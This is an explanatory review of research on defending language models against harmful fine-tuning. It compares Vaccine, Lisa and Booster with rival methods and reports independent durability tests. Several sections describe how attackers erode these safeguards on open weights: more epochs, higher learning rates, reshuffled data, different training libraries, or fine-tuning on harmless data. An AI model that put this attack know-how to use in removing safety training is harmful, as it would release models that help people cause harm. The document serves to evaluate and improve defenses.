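# How durable are Tiansheng Huang's defenses against harmful fine-tuning?

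## What Vaccine, Lisa and Booster do, and how their authors tested them

Before releasing a large language model, developers normally train it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning the model later on data that includes harmful answers weakens its refusals, and a few percent of such data can be enough. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning. Some people do it on purpose, while others do it by accident because they don't notice unsafe examples in an ordinary dataset.

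Tiansheng Huang designed several defenses against harmful fine-tuning as a PhD student at Georgia Tech with Ling Liu. Vaccine and Booster change the safety training, which the papers call the alignment stage. Lisa changes the later training on the user's data, called the fine-tuning stage. Antidote changes the model after fine-tuning.

### Who controls what

Harmful fine-tuning happens in two settings, which differ greatly in how much control the defender has. In a fine-tuning service, a user uploads data, and the provider aligns the base model, chooses the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of epochs (passes over the data), runs the training, keeps the weights and serves the finished model. The developer of an open-weight model loses control at release, because anyone can then train the published parameters further, on any data and for as long as they like.

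*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) all aim to protect a fine-tuning service whose provider is liable for the output of customized models. In the slides of a talk on Booster, Huang (2025) lists the provider's control over both alignment and fine-tuning among the assumptions.

Lisa cannot protect published weights, because it is a way of running the fine-tuning, and an attacker who has the weights would not use it. Vaccine and Booster are applied before anyone else has access to the model, so researchers can test them whether the weights are published or the provider runs the fine-tuning. But a failure on published weights would not refute what their authors claimed.

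### The two measures

Harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe, so lower is safer. The prompts, which are not in the tested model's training data, come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. The moderation model also comes from BeaverTails. Fine-tune accuracy is how well the model does the user's legitimate task. The authors measure both after fine-tuning.

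Harmful score is a rough measure. Huang and colleagues report in the Lisa paper that the moderation model misses 7.71% of harmful data. A low score also doesn't mean that the model often refuses. When asked how to play Russian roulette, a model with Vaccine told the user to download the game from its Russian developer, and the answer counted as harmless.

The Vaccine experiments contain a larger artifact of this kind. A Llama2-7B model with no safety training scored 34.20 after fine-tuning on clean sentiment labels, and 65.60 with 1% harmful data mixed in. Huang and colleagues explain that the clean data had taught the model to reply in single words, which are harmless because they are useless.

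### Vaccine: refusing under pressure

Vaccine is based on a measurement by Huang and colleagues, who compared a model's internal activations (the vectors that each layer passes to the next) on the same safety examples before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activations, and the shift was larger when the user's data contained more harmful examples. They conjecture that this drift breaks the model's refusals. Their evidence is that drift and harmful score rise together, which is suggestive but doesn't establish that drift is the cause.

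The method trains the model to keep giving safe answers while its activations shift in the worst possible direction:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of S(w, ε) ]

Here w stands for the weights and S for the average loss on safety examples, which pair harmful prompts with safe answers. The shifts added at every layer are ε, and ρ is their maximum total size.

Each training step runs the model forward and backward twice. The first pass finds the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's activations, g₁ to g_L, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Layer l then receives the shift

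ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

so that all layers share one budget. In a model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the joint length is 5, and with ρ = 2 the shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6. The second pass applies the shifts, computes the loss again and updates the weights to reduce it. This roughly doubles the time alignment takes, but the provider pays that cost only once.

A larger ρ gives more protection but reduces fine-tune accuracy. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.40 to 44.20 and fine-tune accuracy from 94.40 to 89.00.

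### Lisa: alternating between two datasets

Lisa intervenes while the provider trains on the user's data and leaves the alignment stage unchanged. In its simplest form, it alternates between steps on safety data and steps on user data. Huang and colleagues found that this helped less when safety data got a small share of the steps. The harmful score was 46.0 with 500 of every 1,000 steps on safety data, 48.4 with 100, and 51.6 with none. They attribute this to how far the weights move each time training switches datasets.

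Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, a penalty on straying from the point where the previous phase stopped:

- Safety phase: find w̃ that minimizes S(w) + (μ/2)·‖w − w_prev‖²
- User phase: find w_next that minimizes U(w) + (μ/2)·‖w − w̃‖²

U is the loss on the user's data, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper writes μ as ρ, but it is unrelated to Vaccine's bound, which is also written ρ. By default, Lisa spends 100 steps on safety data for every 900 on user data. The paper proves that the procedure converges if μ is large enough and the losses meet certain conditions, but this result puts no limit on the harmful score.

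The authors tested Lisa's components separately. Alternation without the penalty gave an average harmful score of 46.12, compared with 39.58 for the full method. The penalty without any safety data lowered the harmful score further, to 32.46, but fine-tune accuracy dropped from 94.75 to 87.02. Some of Lisa's protection therefore comes from limiting how much the model changes, while the safety data lets it still learn the user's task.

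### Booster: flattening the harmful loss

Booster returns to the alignment stage and brings in a second dataset, of harmful prompts with harmful answers. Every training step on such data lowers the harmful loss, meaning that the model gets better at producing those answers, including ones it has not seen. Booster simulates one of these steps during alignment and penalizes the fall:

minimize S(w) + λ · [ H(w) − H(w − α·g/‖g‖) ], where g = ∇H(w)

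H is the harmful loss, α is the length of the simulated step, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.6, the penalty is 0.4 times λ, which adds 2.0 to the objective at the default λ of 5. If the step lowers the loss only to 1.9, the penalty adds 0.5.

The penalty depends on the slope of the harmful loss, not its value. A fall from 1.2 to 1.1 adds the same penalty of 0.5, although a model at 1.2 is already closer to giving harmful answers. For a small step, the bracketed term is approximately α‖g‖, so Booster in effect steers training toward weights around which the harmful loss is flat.

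Results from the trained models support this. In the preprint of the same paper, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that ordinary alignment raised the harmful loss from 1.582 to 3.920, while Booster left it at 1.736. They had also tried to raise the harmful loss directly, but the model ended up repeating a single word.

Booster's weak point for durability is that it simulates only one step of an attack that takes thousands. Its formula does not guarantee that the loss stays flat that far from the starting point.

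### The original tests

The three papers test their defenses in the same basic way. Each aligns a model, fine-tunes it on an ordinary task with some unsafe BeaverTails examples mixed in, and compares it with an undefended model that has had plain safety training and then the same fine-tuning. The tasks are SST2 (classifying the sentiment of film reviews), AGNEWS (sorting news articles by topic), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions). All the training uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

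The table gives each paper's main test, on Llama2-7B and SST2. The scores are averages over the range of harmful shares.

| | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models in the paper | OPT-2.7B, Vicuna-7B | OPT-2.7B, Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B |
| Examples in the user's data | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share | 0 to 20% | 0 to 30% | 0 to 20% |
| Learning rate, epochs | 0.00001, 20 | 0.00001, 20 | 0.00001, 20 |
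| Harmful score, undefended | 53.24 | 48.28 | 33.58 |
| Harmful score, defended | 46.44 | 39.58 | 10.94 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, undefended | 94.40 | 95.32 | 90.39 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, defended | 93.40 | 94.75 | 93.03 |

Scores can be compared only within a column. With no harmful data, the undefended model scored 48.60 in the Vaccine paper and 1.30 in the Booster paper, so the two sets of experiments started with models that differed greatly in safety.

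Vaccine's gain is modest. The headline reduction of "up to 9.8%" is a gap of 9.8 points when 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, and the gap is 3.4 points at 20%. Across tasks, the gap ranges from 3.4 points on GSM8K to 13.8 on AlpacaEval. (The paper labels these runs as its default setting of 10% harmful data, but the SST2 figures match the 5% run.) The Vaccine-aligned model already scored 43.80 before any user fine-tuning, so its safety was rather weak to begin with.

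The Lisa paper retested Vaccine under a heavier attack, with 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, and Vaccine lost most of its advantage over the undefended model. When 10% of the user's data was harmful, Vaccine scored 52.7, the undefended model 51.6 and Lisa 40.2 (lower scores are safer). When all of the data was harmful, Vaccine scored 53.4, the undefended model 52.6 and Lisa 44.1. Huang and colleagues concluded that a defense at the alignment stage is not enough by itself.

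Combining Vaccine with Lisa lowered the average from 39.58 for Lisa alone to 32.86. The text reports a 23% improvement over Vaccine alone, but the table shows a drop from 46.86 to 32.86, which is 14.0 points, or about 30%. Lisa's drawback is that it needs extra computation for every customer's request.

Booster's results are much stronger. Its average of 10.94 is 17.26 points below Vaccine's 28.20 and 20.08 points below the 31.02 of RepNoise, a rival method that tries to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful text. The paper's figures for both differences match its table, but it introduces them with "up to" even though its other tables contain larger differences. Averaged over three models, Booster is 23.00 points below Vaccine and 36.17 below RepNoise.

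In the comparison across four tasks, the text instead overstates the advantage, giving 16.7 points over Vaccine and 19.68 over RepNoise, while the table shows 10.52 and 13.50.

AlpacaEval lowers that average. On this task Booster scored 36.70, barely better than the undefended model's 40.70, while Lisa scored 14.30. The AlpacaEval run also lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, so it is hard to tell whether the task or the longer training caused Booster's weak result.

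Length is a plausible cause, because Booster also becomes less effective with more data on SST2. At a 10% harmful share, its score was 3.80 with 500 examples, 8.30 with 1,000 and 50.90 with 2,500, compared with 75.30 for the undefended model at 2,500. Adding Lisa helps considerably. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues report an average score of 1.88 for Booster with Lisa across harmful shares from 5% to 20%, compared with 11.48 for Booster alone.

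Some features of the tests make all the methods look more effective than they are. The harmful examples in the attack, the safety examples and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails, and Booster's simulated attack uses harmful data from the same distribution as the real one. An attacker with a different kind of harmful data would be harder to defend against.

The papers also give no error bars, but the Booster experiments give a rough idea of the noise. Setting either λ or α to zero turns Booster back into plain safety training. Those two runs scored 27.00 and 31.80, and the undefended model in the main test scored 33.70. A spread of nearly seven points is too small to account for Booster's lead on SST2, but it could account for several of the gains reported for Vaccine.

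Booster is also sensitive to its settings. Raising λ from 5 to 100 increased the harmful score from 8.30 to 77.20, and raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased it to 72.40. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best values differ from task to task and that a provider has to fix them before knowing what users will upload.

The choice of setting matters most for the learning rate. In all three papers, the learning rate for fine-tuning is 0.00001. Huang and colleagues explain in the appendix to the Vaccine paper that they kept it low because a higher rate made the harmful effect stronger without improving accuracy on the user's task. That is a sensible policy for a provider, who sets the rate, but someone who has downloaded the weights can set it as high as they like.

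## How the defenses fare as baselines in other researchers' papers

Researchers who propose a new defense normally test older ones alongside it as baselines. Several papers use Vaccine, Lisa and Booster this way, some with attacks that Huang did not use.

Two of the most detailed comparisons come from Monash University papers that share three authors. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense for fine-tuning services. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes BECON, which is also meant for models with published weights. Where both papers report results for a fine-tuning service, their scores for the older defenses are identical, so those scores count as one set of runs.

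### Results in a fine-tuning service

The Antibody experiments keep Huang's basic attack, which is 20 epochs of LoRA training at a learning rate of 0.00001 on 1,000 user examples, 20% of them harmful by default. The main change is in the data. Nguyen and colleagues note that in earlier work, including the Booster paper, some BeaverTails examples appear in more than one of the alignment, attack and test sets. They built three sets that don't overlap and averaged most results over three runs.

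The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B. AlpacaEval is the exception to the design, with 700 examples, 100 epochs and a single run.

| | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 | 39.48 |
| Vaccine | 44.16 | 39.73 | 23.60 | 55.94 |
| Lisa | 22.94 | 20.93 | 5.86 | 11.44 |
| Booster | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 | 36.91 |
| Booster with Lisa | 2.52 | 1.71 | 1.29 | not tested |
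| Antibody | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 24.18 |

Booster removes more than half of the harm on the first three tasks, even with the overlap gone. It barely helps on AlpacaEval, as Huang also found.

Lisa has the best score on AlpacaEval, well ahead of Antibody, but it is less accurate on the user's task. It scores 9.23% on GSM8K, compared with 10.90% for the undefended model and 16.27% for Booster.

Vaccine does badly. The Antibody paper has nine combinations of model and task, excluding AlpacaEval. The model with Vaccine scored worse than the undefended one in six of them, and Lisa and Booster beat the undefended model in all nine.

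How much Booster helps depends on the model. On SST2, it lowered the score from 33.86 to 3.96 for Qwen2-7B, but only from 40.77 to 28.47 for Gemma2-9B. The BECON paper adds a newer model, Qwen3-4B, for which Booster lowered the score from 17.45 to 3.96 on SST2 but only from 7.77 to 6.91 on GSM8K.

Booster combined with Lisa performs best among Huang's methods. Averaged over the first three tasks, the combination scored 1.84 on Llama2-7B, 1.67 on Qwen2-7B and 2.72 on Gemma2-9B. On Gemma2-9B, that is better than Antibody (4.71) and far better than Booster alone (23.27). A provider who controls both stages could therefore get most of the protection of Antibody, the newer method, by combining the two older ones, but would lose some accuracy on Llama2-7B.

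A second source on Lisa is probably not independent, although it appears to be. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) present the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which weights each user example and gives less weight to those that conflict with the safety data. In their comparison on SST2, increasing the share of harmful data from 5% to 20% raises Lisa's harmful score from 14.50 to 39.10 and the undefended model's from 21.90 to 61.70. They argue that Lisa needs more safety data as the harmful share grows because it cannot reduce the influence of harmful examples.

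However, the averages Hu and colleagues give for the undefended model, Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster match those in the Booster paper to the second decimal, so they most likely copied these baselines instead of rerunning them. Two of Hu's coauthors, Li Shen and Dacheng Tao, have also written a paper with Huang on another defense.

The Antibody runs are better evidence, and Lisa does better in them. When the share of harmful data rose from 5% to 25% on GSM8K, Lisa's harmful score rose only from 3.05 to 8.16, while the undefended model's rose from 10.68 to 27.85.

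### Longer and harder attacks

All of the results above, apart from AlpacaEval, use a short attack at a low learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of epochs and the learning rate for Booster and Antibody. Booster's harmful score climbed steeply as training went from 10 epochs to 100, and again as the learning rate rose, though they show this only in a plot without printed values. Antibody stayed below 10 at every number of epochs but began to fail at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the paper lists large learning rates as a limitation.

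On GSM8K with 20% harmful data, Booster's score rose with the number of examples, from 1.62 with 500 to 9.06 with 1,000, 31.76 with 1,500 and 44.49 with 2,500. Because the number of epochs stayed at 20, more data also meant more training steps, from roughly 600 to 3,100. Huang's own tests on SST2 showed the same pattern.

Hu and colleagues instead raised the share of harmful data beyond 20%, the highest level in Huang's main test of Booster. Booster's score was 40.60 at 30%, 68.40 at 40%, and between 75 and 78 from 50% upward. They did not test an undefended model at these higher shares.

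The BECON paper contains the most direct test of Vaccine and Booster on published weights. The attacker fine-tunes Llama2-7B on harmful data alone and chooses the training settings. Lisa does not apply to this attack. The comparison also includes RepNoise and TAR, two defenses designed for published weights. TAR simulates attacks during safety training and tries to keep the loss on harmful data high after them.

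Harmful score by number of epochs:

| Epochs | Vaccine | Booster | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 13.02 | 42.63 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 16.31 | 50.64 |
| 20 | 30.04 | 24.32 | 27.47 | 15.74 | 54.51 |
| 50 | 55.08 | 48.78 | 50.21 | 43.35 | 55.08 |
| 75 | 56.94 | 49.21 | 50.50 | 53.51 | 55.79 |
| 100 | 59.37 | 51.93 | 52.50 | 55.79 | 54.94 |

Harmful score by learning rate:

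| Learning rate | Vaccine | Booster | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 10.16 | 28.47 |
| 0.00001 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 13.02 | 42.63 |
| 0.00005 | 35.62 | 34.48 | 34.33 | 9.63 | 56.08 |
| 0.0001 | 54.36 | 49.07 | 47.93 | 54.51 | 55.79 |
| 0.0005 | 55.94 | 55.65 | 54.79 | 52.36 | 54.08 |
| 0.001 | 57.80 | 56.22 | 54.51 | 56.08 | 54.94 |

The rows for 5 epochs and for a learning rate of 0.00001 have the same scores. Evidently the first set of runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 throughout, and the second always trained for 5 epochs.

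Vaccine, Booster and the new method, BECON, all hold up well against the smallest attacks and fail against the largest. BECON is slightly worse than Booster in five of the six epoch settings and slightly better in five of the six learning-rate settings. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

Neither table includes an undefended model, so the low scores are hard to interpret. The paper reports undefended scores only for the fine-tuning service. On GSM8K, the undefended model's score rose from 0.81 before the attack to 23.94 after it, compared with 9.06 for Booster and 3.72 for BECON. In the harmful-only tests, some of the apparent protection at 5 epochs may be due to a weak attack. TAR's score of 42.63 shows that the same attack could do serious damage, but the TAR model had different safety training, so it cannot serve as the undefended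 baseline.

Each score in the two tables also comes from a single run. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch attack with three random seeds, RepNoise scored 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed between 24 and 28. They did not repeat the runs for Vaccine or Booster. Gaps of a few points between methods therefore mean little. However, a rise from below 2 to above 50 is too large and regular to be noise.

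Absolute scores are not comparable between papers either. After 20 epochs on purely harmful data at a learning rate of 0.00001, Booster scored 24.32 in the BECON experiments and 76.60 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different test prompts and batch sizes, and probably different safety data. The papers agree that Booster's protection shrinks as the attack grows.

### Why learning rate and epochs matter

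Booster is designed to place the model where the harmful loss is nearly flat. In plain gradient descent, each step's length is the learning rate times the slope, so a flat region slows the attacker down.

Suppose the flat stretch is 1 unit wide and has a slope of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers 0.001 units, so the attacker needs 1,000 steps to cross it. Raising the learning rate to 1 cuts this to 100 steps. The attacker can also keep the lower rate and train for longer. Once the weights reach steeper ground, the harmful loss falls quickly.

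The example overstates how much flatness slows fine-tuning, because the optimizers used in practice rescale small gradients. AdamW, which both Monash papers use, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a steady slope of 0.01 moves a weight about as far per step as a slope of 1 would. How far the weight moves overall depends mainly on the learning rate times the number of steps.

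The BECON tables fit this account rather well. An attacker who trains for 5 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 can do ten times as much fine-tuning by training for 50 epochs or by raising the rate to 0.0001. Booster scored almost the same either way (48.78 with more epochs and 49.07 with the higher rate), as did Vaccine (55.08 and 54.36). RepNoise's scores differed more (43.35 and 54.51), but they also vary a lot between runs.

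Rescaling may also help explain why Booster does better when most of the data is benign. Nguyen and colleagues measured gradients at the start of fine-tuning, after an alignment stage closely related to Booster's. Harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones, so the benign examples largely determined the direction of each update. When all of the data is harmful, the harmful gradient alone determines the direction, and the optimizer scales it up.

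The BECON paper also has a theorem about how long such a defense can last. It concerns the gap between the current harmful loss and the lowest loss the attacker could reach. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss, and a high κ tends to slow gradient descent. For κ above 2 and a learning rate that is not extremely small, the bound has this form:

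gap after T steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3T) · (initial gap) − C

C grows with the learning rate and the size of the harmful gradients during fine-tuning, so BECON combines a penalty much like Booster's, which keeps these gradients small, with another that increases κ.

Even with C at zero, the guarantee weakens as training continues. If κ is 1,000, the bound keeps 74% of the initial gap after 100 steps but only 5% after 1,000. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent over the whole dataset, and neither assumption holds in language model fine-tuning. The theorem is best read as an argument for delay, not permanent protection.

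### The defender's own settings

A defense can also fail because the provider configured it badly. Vaccine depends on ρ, the size of its simulated shifts. Booster depends on λ, the weight of its penalty, and α, the length of its simulated step. Huang and colleagues found that poor settings can undo Booster's protection.

This weakness is separate from sensitivity to the attacker's learning rate. Better tuning can fix it if values chosen on known tasks also work on data the provider hasn't seen. But the owner of a downloaded copy can train for longer whatever the values of ρ, λ and α.

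The Antibody paper offers some evidence that Booster's usual settings could be improved. Antibody's alignment method reduces to Booster when the penalty strength is constant. Adapting the strength at every step lowered Booster's harmful score on AGNEWS from 15.88 to 8.97.

The amount of safety data matters even more. Booster averaged 13.08 over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K with 4,972 safety examples and as many harmful ones, 24.99 with 2,500 of each, and 39.34 with 1,000 of each. The last figure is worse than the 31.60 of an undefended model aligned on the full safety set.

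*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, lists "configuration-robust defense" among the main open problems. It also finds that a defense's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and on how well the model was aligned beforehand, which fits Booster's uneven results on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B. A hybrid of Vaccine and Booster appeared in September 2026, but its test used ten prompts and one run per configuration, too few to show whether combining the two defenses helps.

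The defenses' sensitivity to settings is also a reason for caution about rivals' comparisons. Researchers who propose a new method have a reason to want it to win, and they usually spend more effort tuning it than tuning the baselines. Neither Monash paper reports the ρ it used for Vaccine or the λ and α it used for Booster, although both teams published their code.

Still, some of the Monash teams' results suggest that they treated Huang's defenses fairly. They report that Lisa beats Antibody on AlpacaEval, that Booster with Lisa beats Antibody on Gemma2-9B, and that Booster usually beats BECON when only the number of epochs changes. Their finding about large learning rates also agrees with Huang's later work.

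Vaccine's poor result in the fine-tuning service is more doubtful. In Huang's Booster paper, Vaccine averaged about five points better than the undefended model on SST2, but in the Antibody runs it was almost eight points worse. A badly chosen ρ or the removal of overlapping data could explain the difference. Another possible cause is that Vaccine trains new LoRA matrices on the user's data, while the other methods continue with the ones from alignment. Telling which of these factors matters would require a rerun that varies them one at a time.

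## Independent tests of whether such safeguards last on open-weight models

Several teams have tested safeguards of this kind without a rival defense to promote. In the best-known study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which first appeared in December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. They tested RepNoise and TAR, whose designers had clearly described the attacker that each defense should withstand. They did not test any of Huang's methods.

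### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise pushes a model's representations of harmful text toward random noise. The RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The version of TAR that Qi and colleagues examined is meant to make a model forget knowledge useful for biological weapons. Before the simulated attacks, it scrambles the model's representations of that material. Its designers claimed that it resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The measure is accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where random guessing scores 25%.

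Qi and colleagues attacked the published models with the designers' own settings, then varied small details, starting with the order of the data. The original RepNoise code never shuffled the attack data, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. When they shuffled the data and used five random seeds, the published results fell within the range of outcomes, but at two of the three learning rates the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

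TAR failed in the same way. Before any attack, the TAR-protected model answered about 25% of the biology questions correctly. TAR's designers had reported that two of three attacks left accuracy at about that level and the third raised it to about 45%. In independent tests with five random seeds per attack, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The best run matters most because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

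When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training code with a widely used library, attacks on both RepNoise and TAR became more reliable, and the model defended with RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended one. With a slight change to the learning-rate schedule, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed worked consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had been effective mainly because it made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable.

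The attacks worked even with harmless data. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers. The TAR model's hazardous knowledge largely came back after training on biology text that the defense was designed to leave alone. Such text should not teach the hazardous facts, so the model had probably never lost them.

Qi and colleagues advise designers to limit their claims to a stated threat model (a description of what the attacker can do) and to test thoroughly within it. They compare this to a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies only that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

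The lessons about testing also apply to Vaccine and Booster, because their main scores are averages, which can hide the worst case. In the TAR paper, for example, only 2 of the 28 attacks in the average used LoRA, although LoRA largely broke the defense.

The claim that Vaccine and Booster would fail as RepNoise and TAR did is only an inference. Booster, like TAR, simulates an attack, but it simulates only a single step, and neither Vaccine nor Booster tries to erase knowledge. In a fine-tuning service, the provider also chooses the software and the schedule. A customer could still submit the same job several times or upload harmless data that happens to weaken refusals.

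### Longer attacks on Vaccine and Booster

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested Vaccine and Booster directly in *A Few Steps Further*, which examines how defenses hold up as an ordinary attack continues. This revised version was in circulation by October 2026. In an earlier version from May 2026, titled *One Step to the Side*, they used a different attack and made the stronger claim that it defeated every defense tested.

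The team applied six defenses to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Besides Vaccine and Booster, the defenses were SDD, CTRAP, an adapted unlearning method and VAA, which gives extra weight to safety examples that fine-tuning tends to erase. The team then fine-tuned each defended model for three epochs on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, with no harmless data mixed in. It repeated this at three learning rates, from Huang's usual 0.00001 up to 0.0001, for a total of 72 runs, and ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

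Each run used 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. Huang's main test of Booster used at most 4,000 (200 harmful examples over 20 epochs). Only the retest of Vaccine in the Lisa paper used more than 27,000, with up to 100,000.

Zloczower and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request. A refusal scores close to 0, and a vague answer scores less than a detailed one. An average of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the answers were harmful, and these scores cannot be converted into the harmful scores in Huang's papers. They also tracked general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

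Harmfulness ended higher than it started in all 72 runs. The average rise was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393. The model's general ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker did not have to damage the model to make it harmful. Zloczower and colleagues show the result for undefended Llama-2 only in a plot, without a printed value, so it is hard to say how much harm Vaccine prevented.

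The comparison is clearer on Llama-3.1, where all six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 at the highest learning rate, while the undefended model ended at 0.528. Booster is within that range, but its separate scores, on this model and the others, also appear only in plots. After three epochs at this rate, neither Vaccine nor Booster made a meaningful difference on Llama-3.1.

The exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But that model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on the general tests compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and its score fell to 0.378 at the highest rate. VAA was less durable on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255.

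The study is limited because each run used one seed, all the attack data came from one dataset, and the team tested only six of the fifteen defenses it surveyed. The team chose Vaccine's settings through a search that balanced safety against ability, but does not list Booster among the methods it tuned this way. The study used BeaverTails for both defense and attack, as Huang's own tests did, which should, if anything, have helped the defenses.

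A separate benchmark supports the result for Booster. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack instead of just one. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless.

Averaged across the malicious attacks, models defended with Booster scored within 0.04 of the undefended models on StrongREJECT, for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain this small difference, because the same implementation had reduced the score after an attack from 0.18 to 0.03 in a preliminary check on Llama-2-7B.

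Hossain and colleagues tested T-Vaccine, a later variant of Vaccine that Huang co-wrote and that perturbs only selected layers. They did not test the original. On the Llama models, T-Vaccine's average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70, and the defense itself cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 0.4 to 0.08. They note that T-Vaccine's designers measured usefulness only after further fine-tuning, so the designers may not have intended the model to perform well before it.

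The two studies used different prompts and judges, so their scores are not comparable. Hossain and colleagues used two StrongREJECT judges to score the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks, and got averages of 0.85 and 0.76.

### Why the protection wears off

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defenses fail because their protection is local. Safety training teaches a model to withhold harmful answers without removing its ability to give them, so some settings of the weights still produce a model that is both harmful and capable. A defense can make those settings harder to reach, but only within the region its training covers. That region consists of activation shifts up to size ρ for Vaccine and one simulated step of length α for Booster. Nothing keeps the model in that region after release, so an attacker who keeps training eventually moves it outside.

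Experiments by Qi and colleagues give good support to the premise that the ability to produce harmful answers survives, since fine-tuning on harmless data brought those answers back. The formulas of Vaccine and Booster imply that their reach is limited. The BECON results are also consistent with this, as the earlier example of a flat stretch shows.

The 72 rises in harmfulness are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any model trained on thousands of harmful answers will become more harmful, whatever the reason its defense fails. The count also gives a rise of 0.022 the same weight as one of 0.520.

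A more specific prediction is that harmfulness should stay low for a while in a defended model and climb later than in an undefended one. In most defended runs, however, it climbed within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. For most of these defenses, the protected region must therefore have been small compared with the distance the attack covered.

VAA's result on Zephyr is harder to explain, because VAA belongs to the same family as Vaccine but remained effective at all three learning rates. Perhaps its protected region was too large for fine-tuning to cross in three epochs. If so, the locality argument cannot be used to predict which defenses will fail within a given attack budget.

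The model's low ability is another possible explanation, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to detailed and convincing answers. Hossain and colleagues found that small models scored lower after attacks mainly because their harmful answers were of lower quality, not because they refused more often.

Distance doesn't explain every failure either. Qi and colleagues changed TAR's attack schedule but kept the same number of steps and peak learning rate. The average rate was lower, so the attack involved less training in total, yet it worked better. A defense can evidently fail close to its starting point if the attack differs slightly from those its designers simulated.

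The locality argument is a good reason to doubt that Vaccine or Booster could protect published weights permanently, but only experiments can show how long their protection would last.

### Preventing an attack or raising its cost

A defense that eventually fails may still be worth having if breaking it takes enough training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) defines two standards. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of the attack, and let φ be the highest level the defender will accept.

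- Strong resistance: f(t) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attack lasts.
- Weak resistance: f(t) ≤ φ up to some number of steps, ideally more than the attacker can afford.

Weak resistance is the more common goal. In *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues try to maximize the number of training steps that a successful attack needs. Strong resistance is so demanding that Rosati and colleagues think showing it will require a theoretical proof. No finite attack can confirm strong resistance, though experiments have ruled it out for Vaccine and Booster on published weights.

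Weak resistance depends on how long a defense delays harm. A defender might accept a harmful score of up to 10. In the BECON experiments, Vaccine and Booster stayed within that limit for at least 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, but for fewer than 5 at 0.00005.

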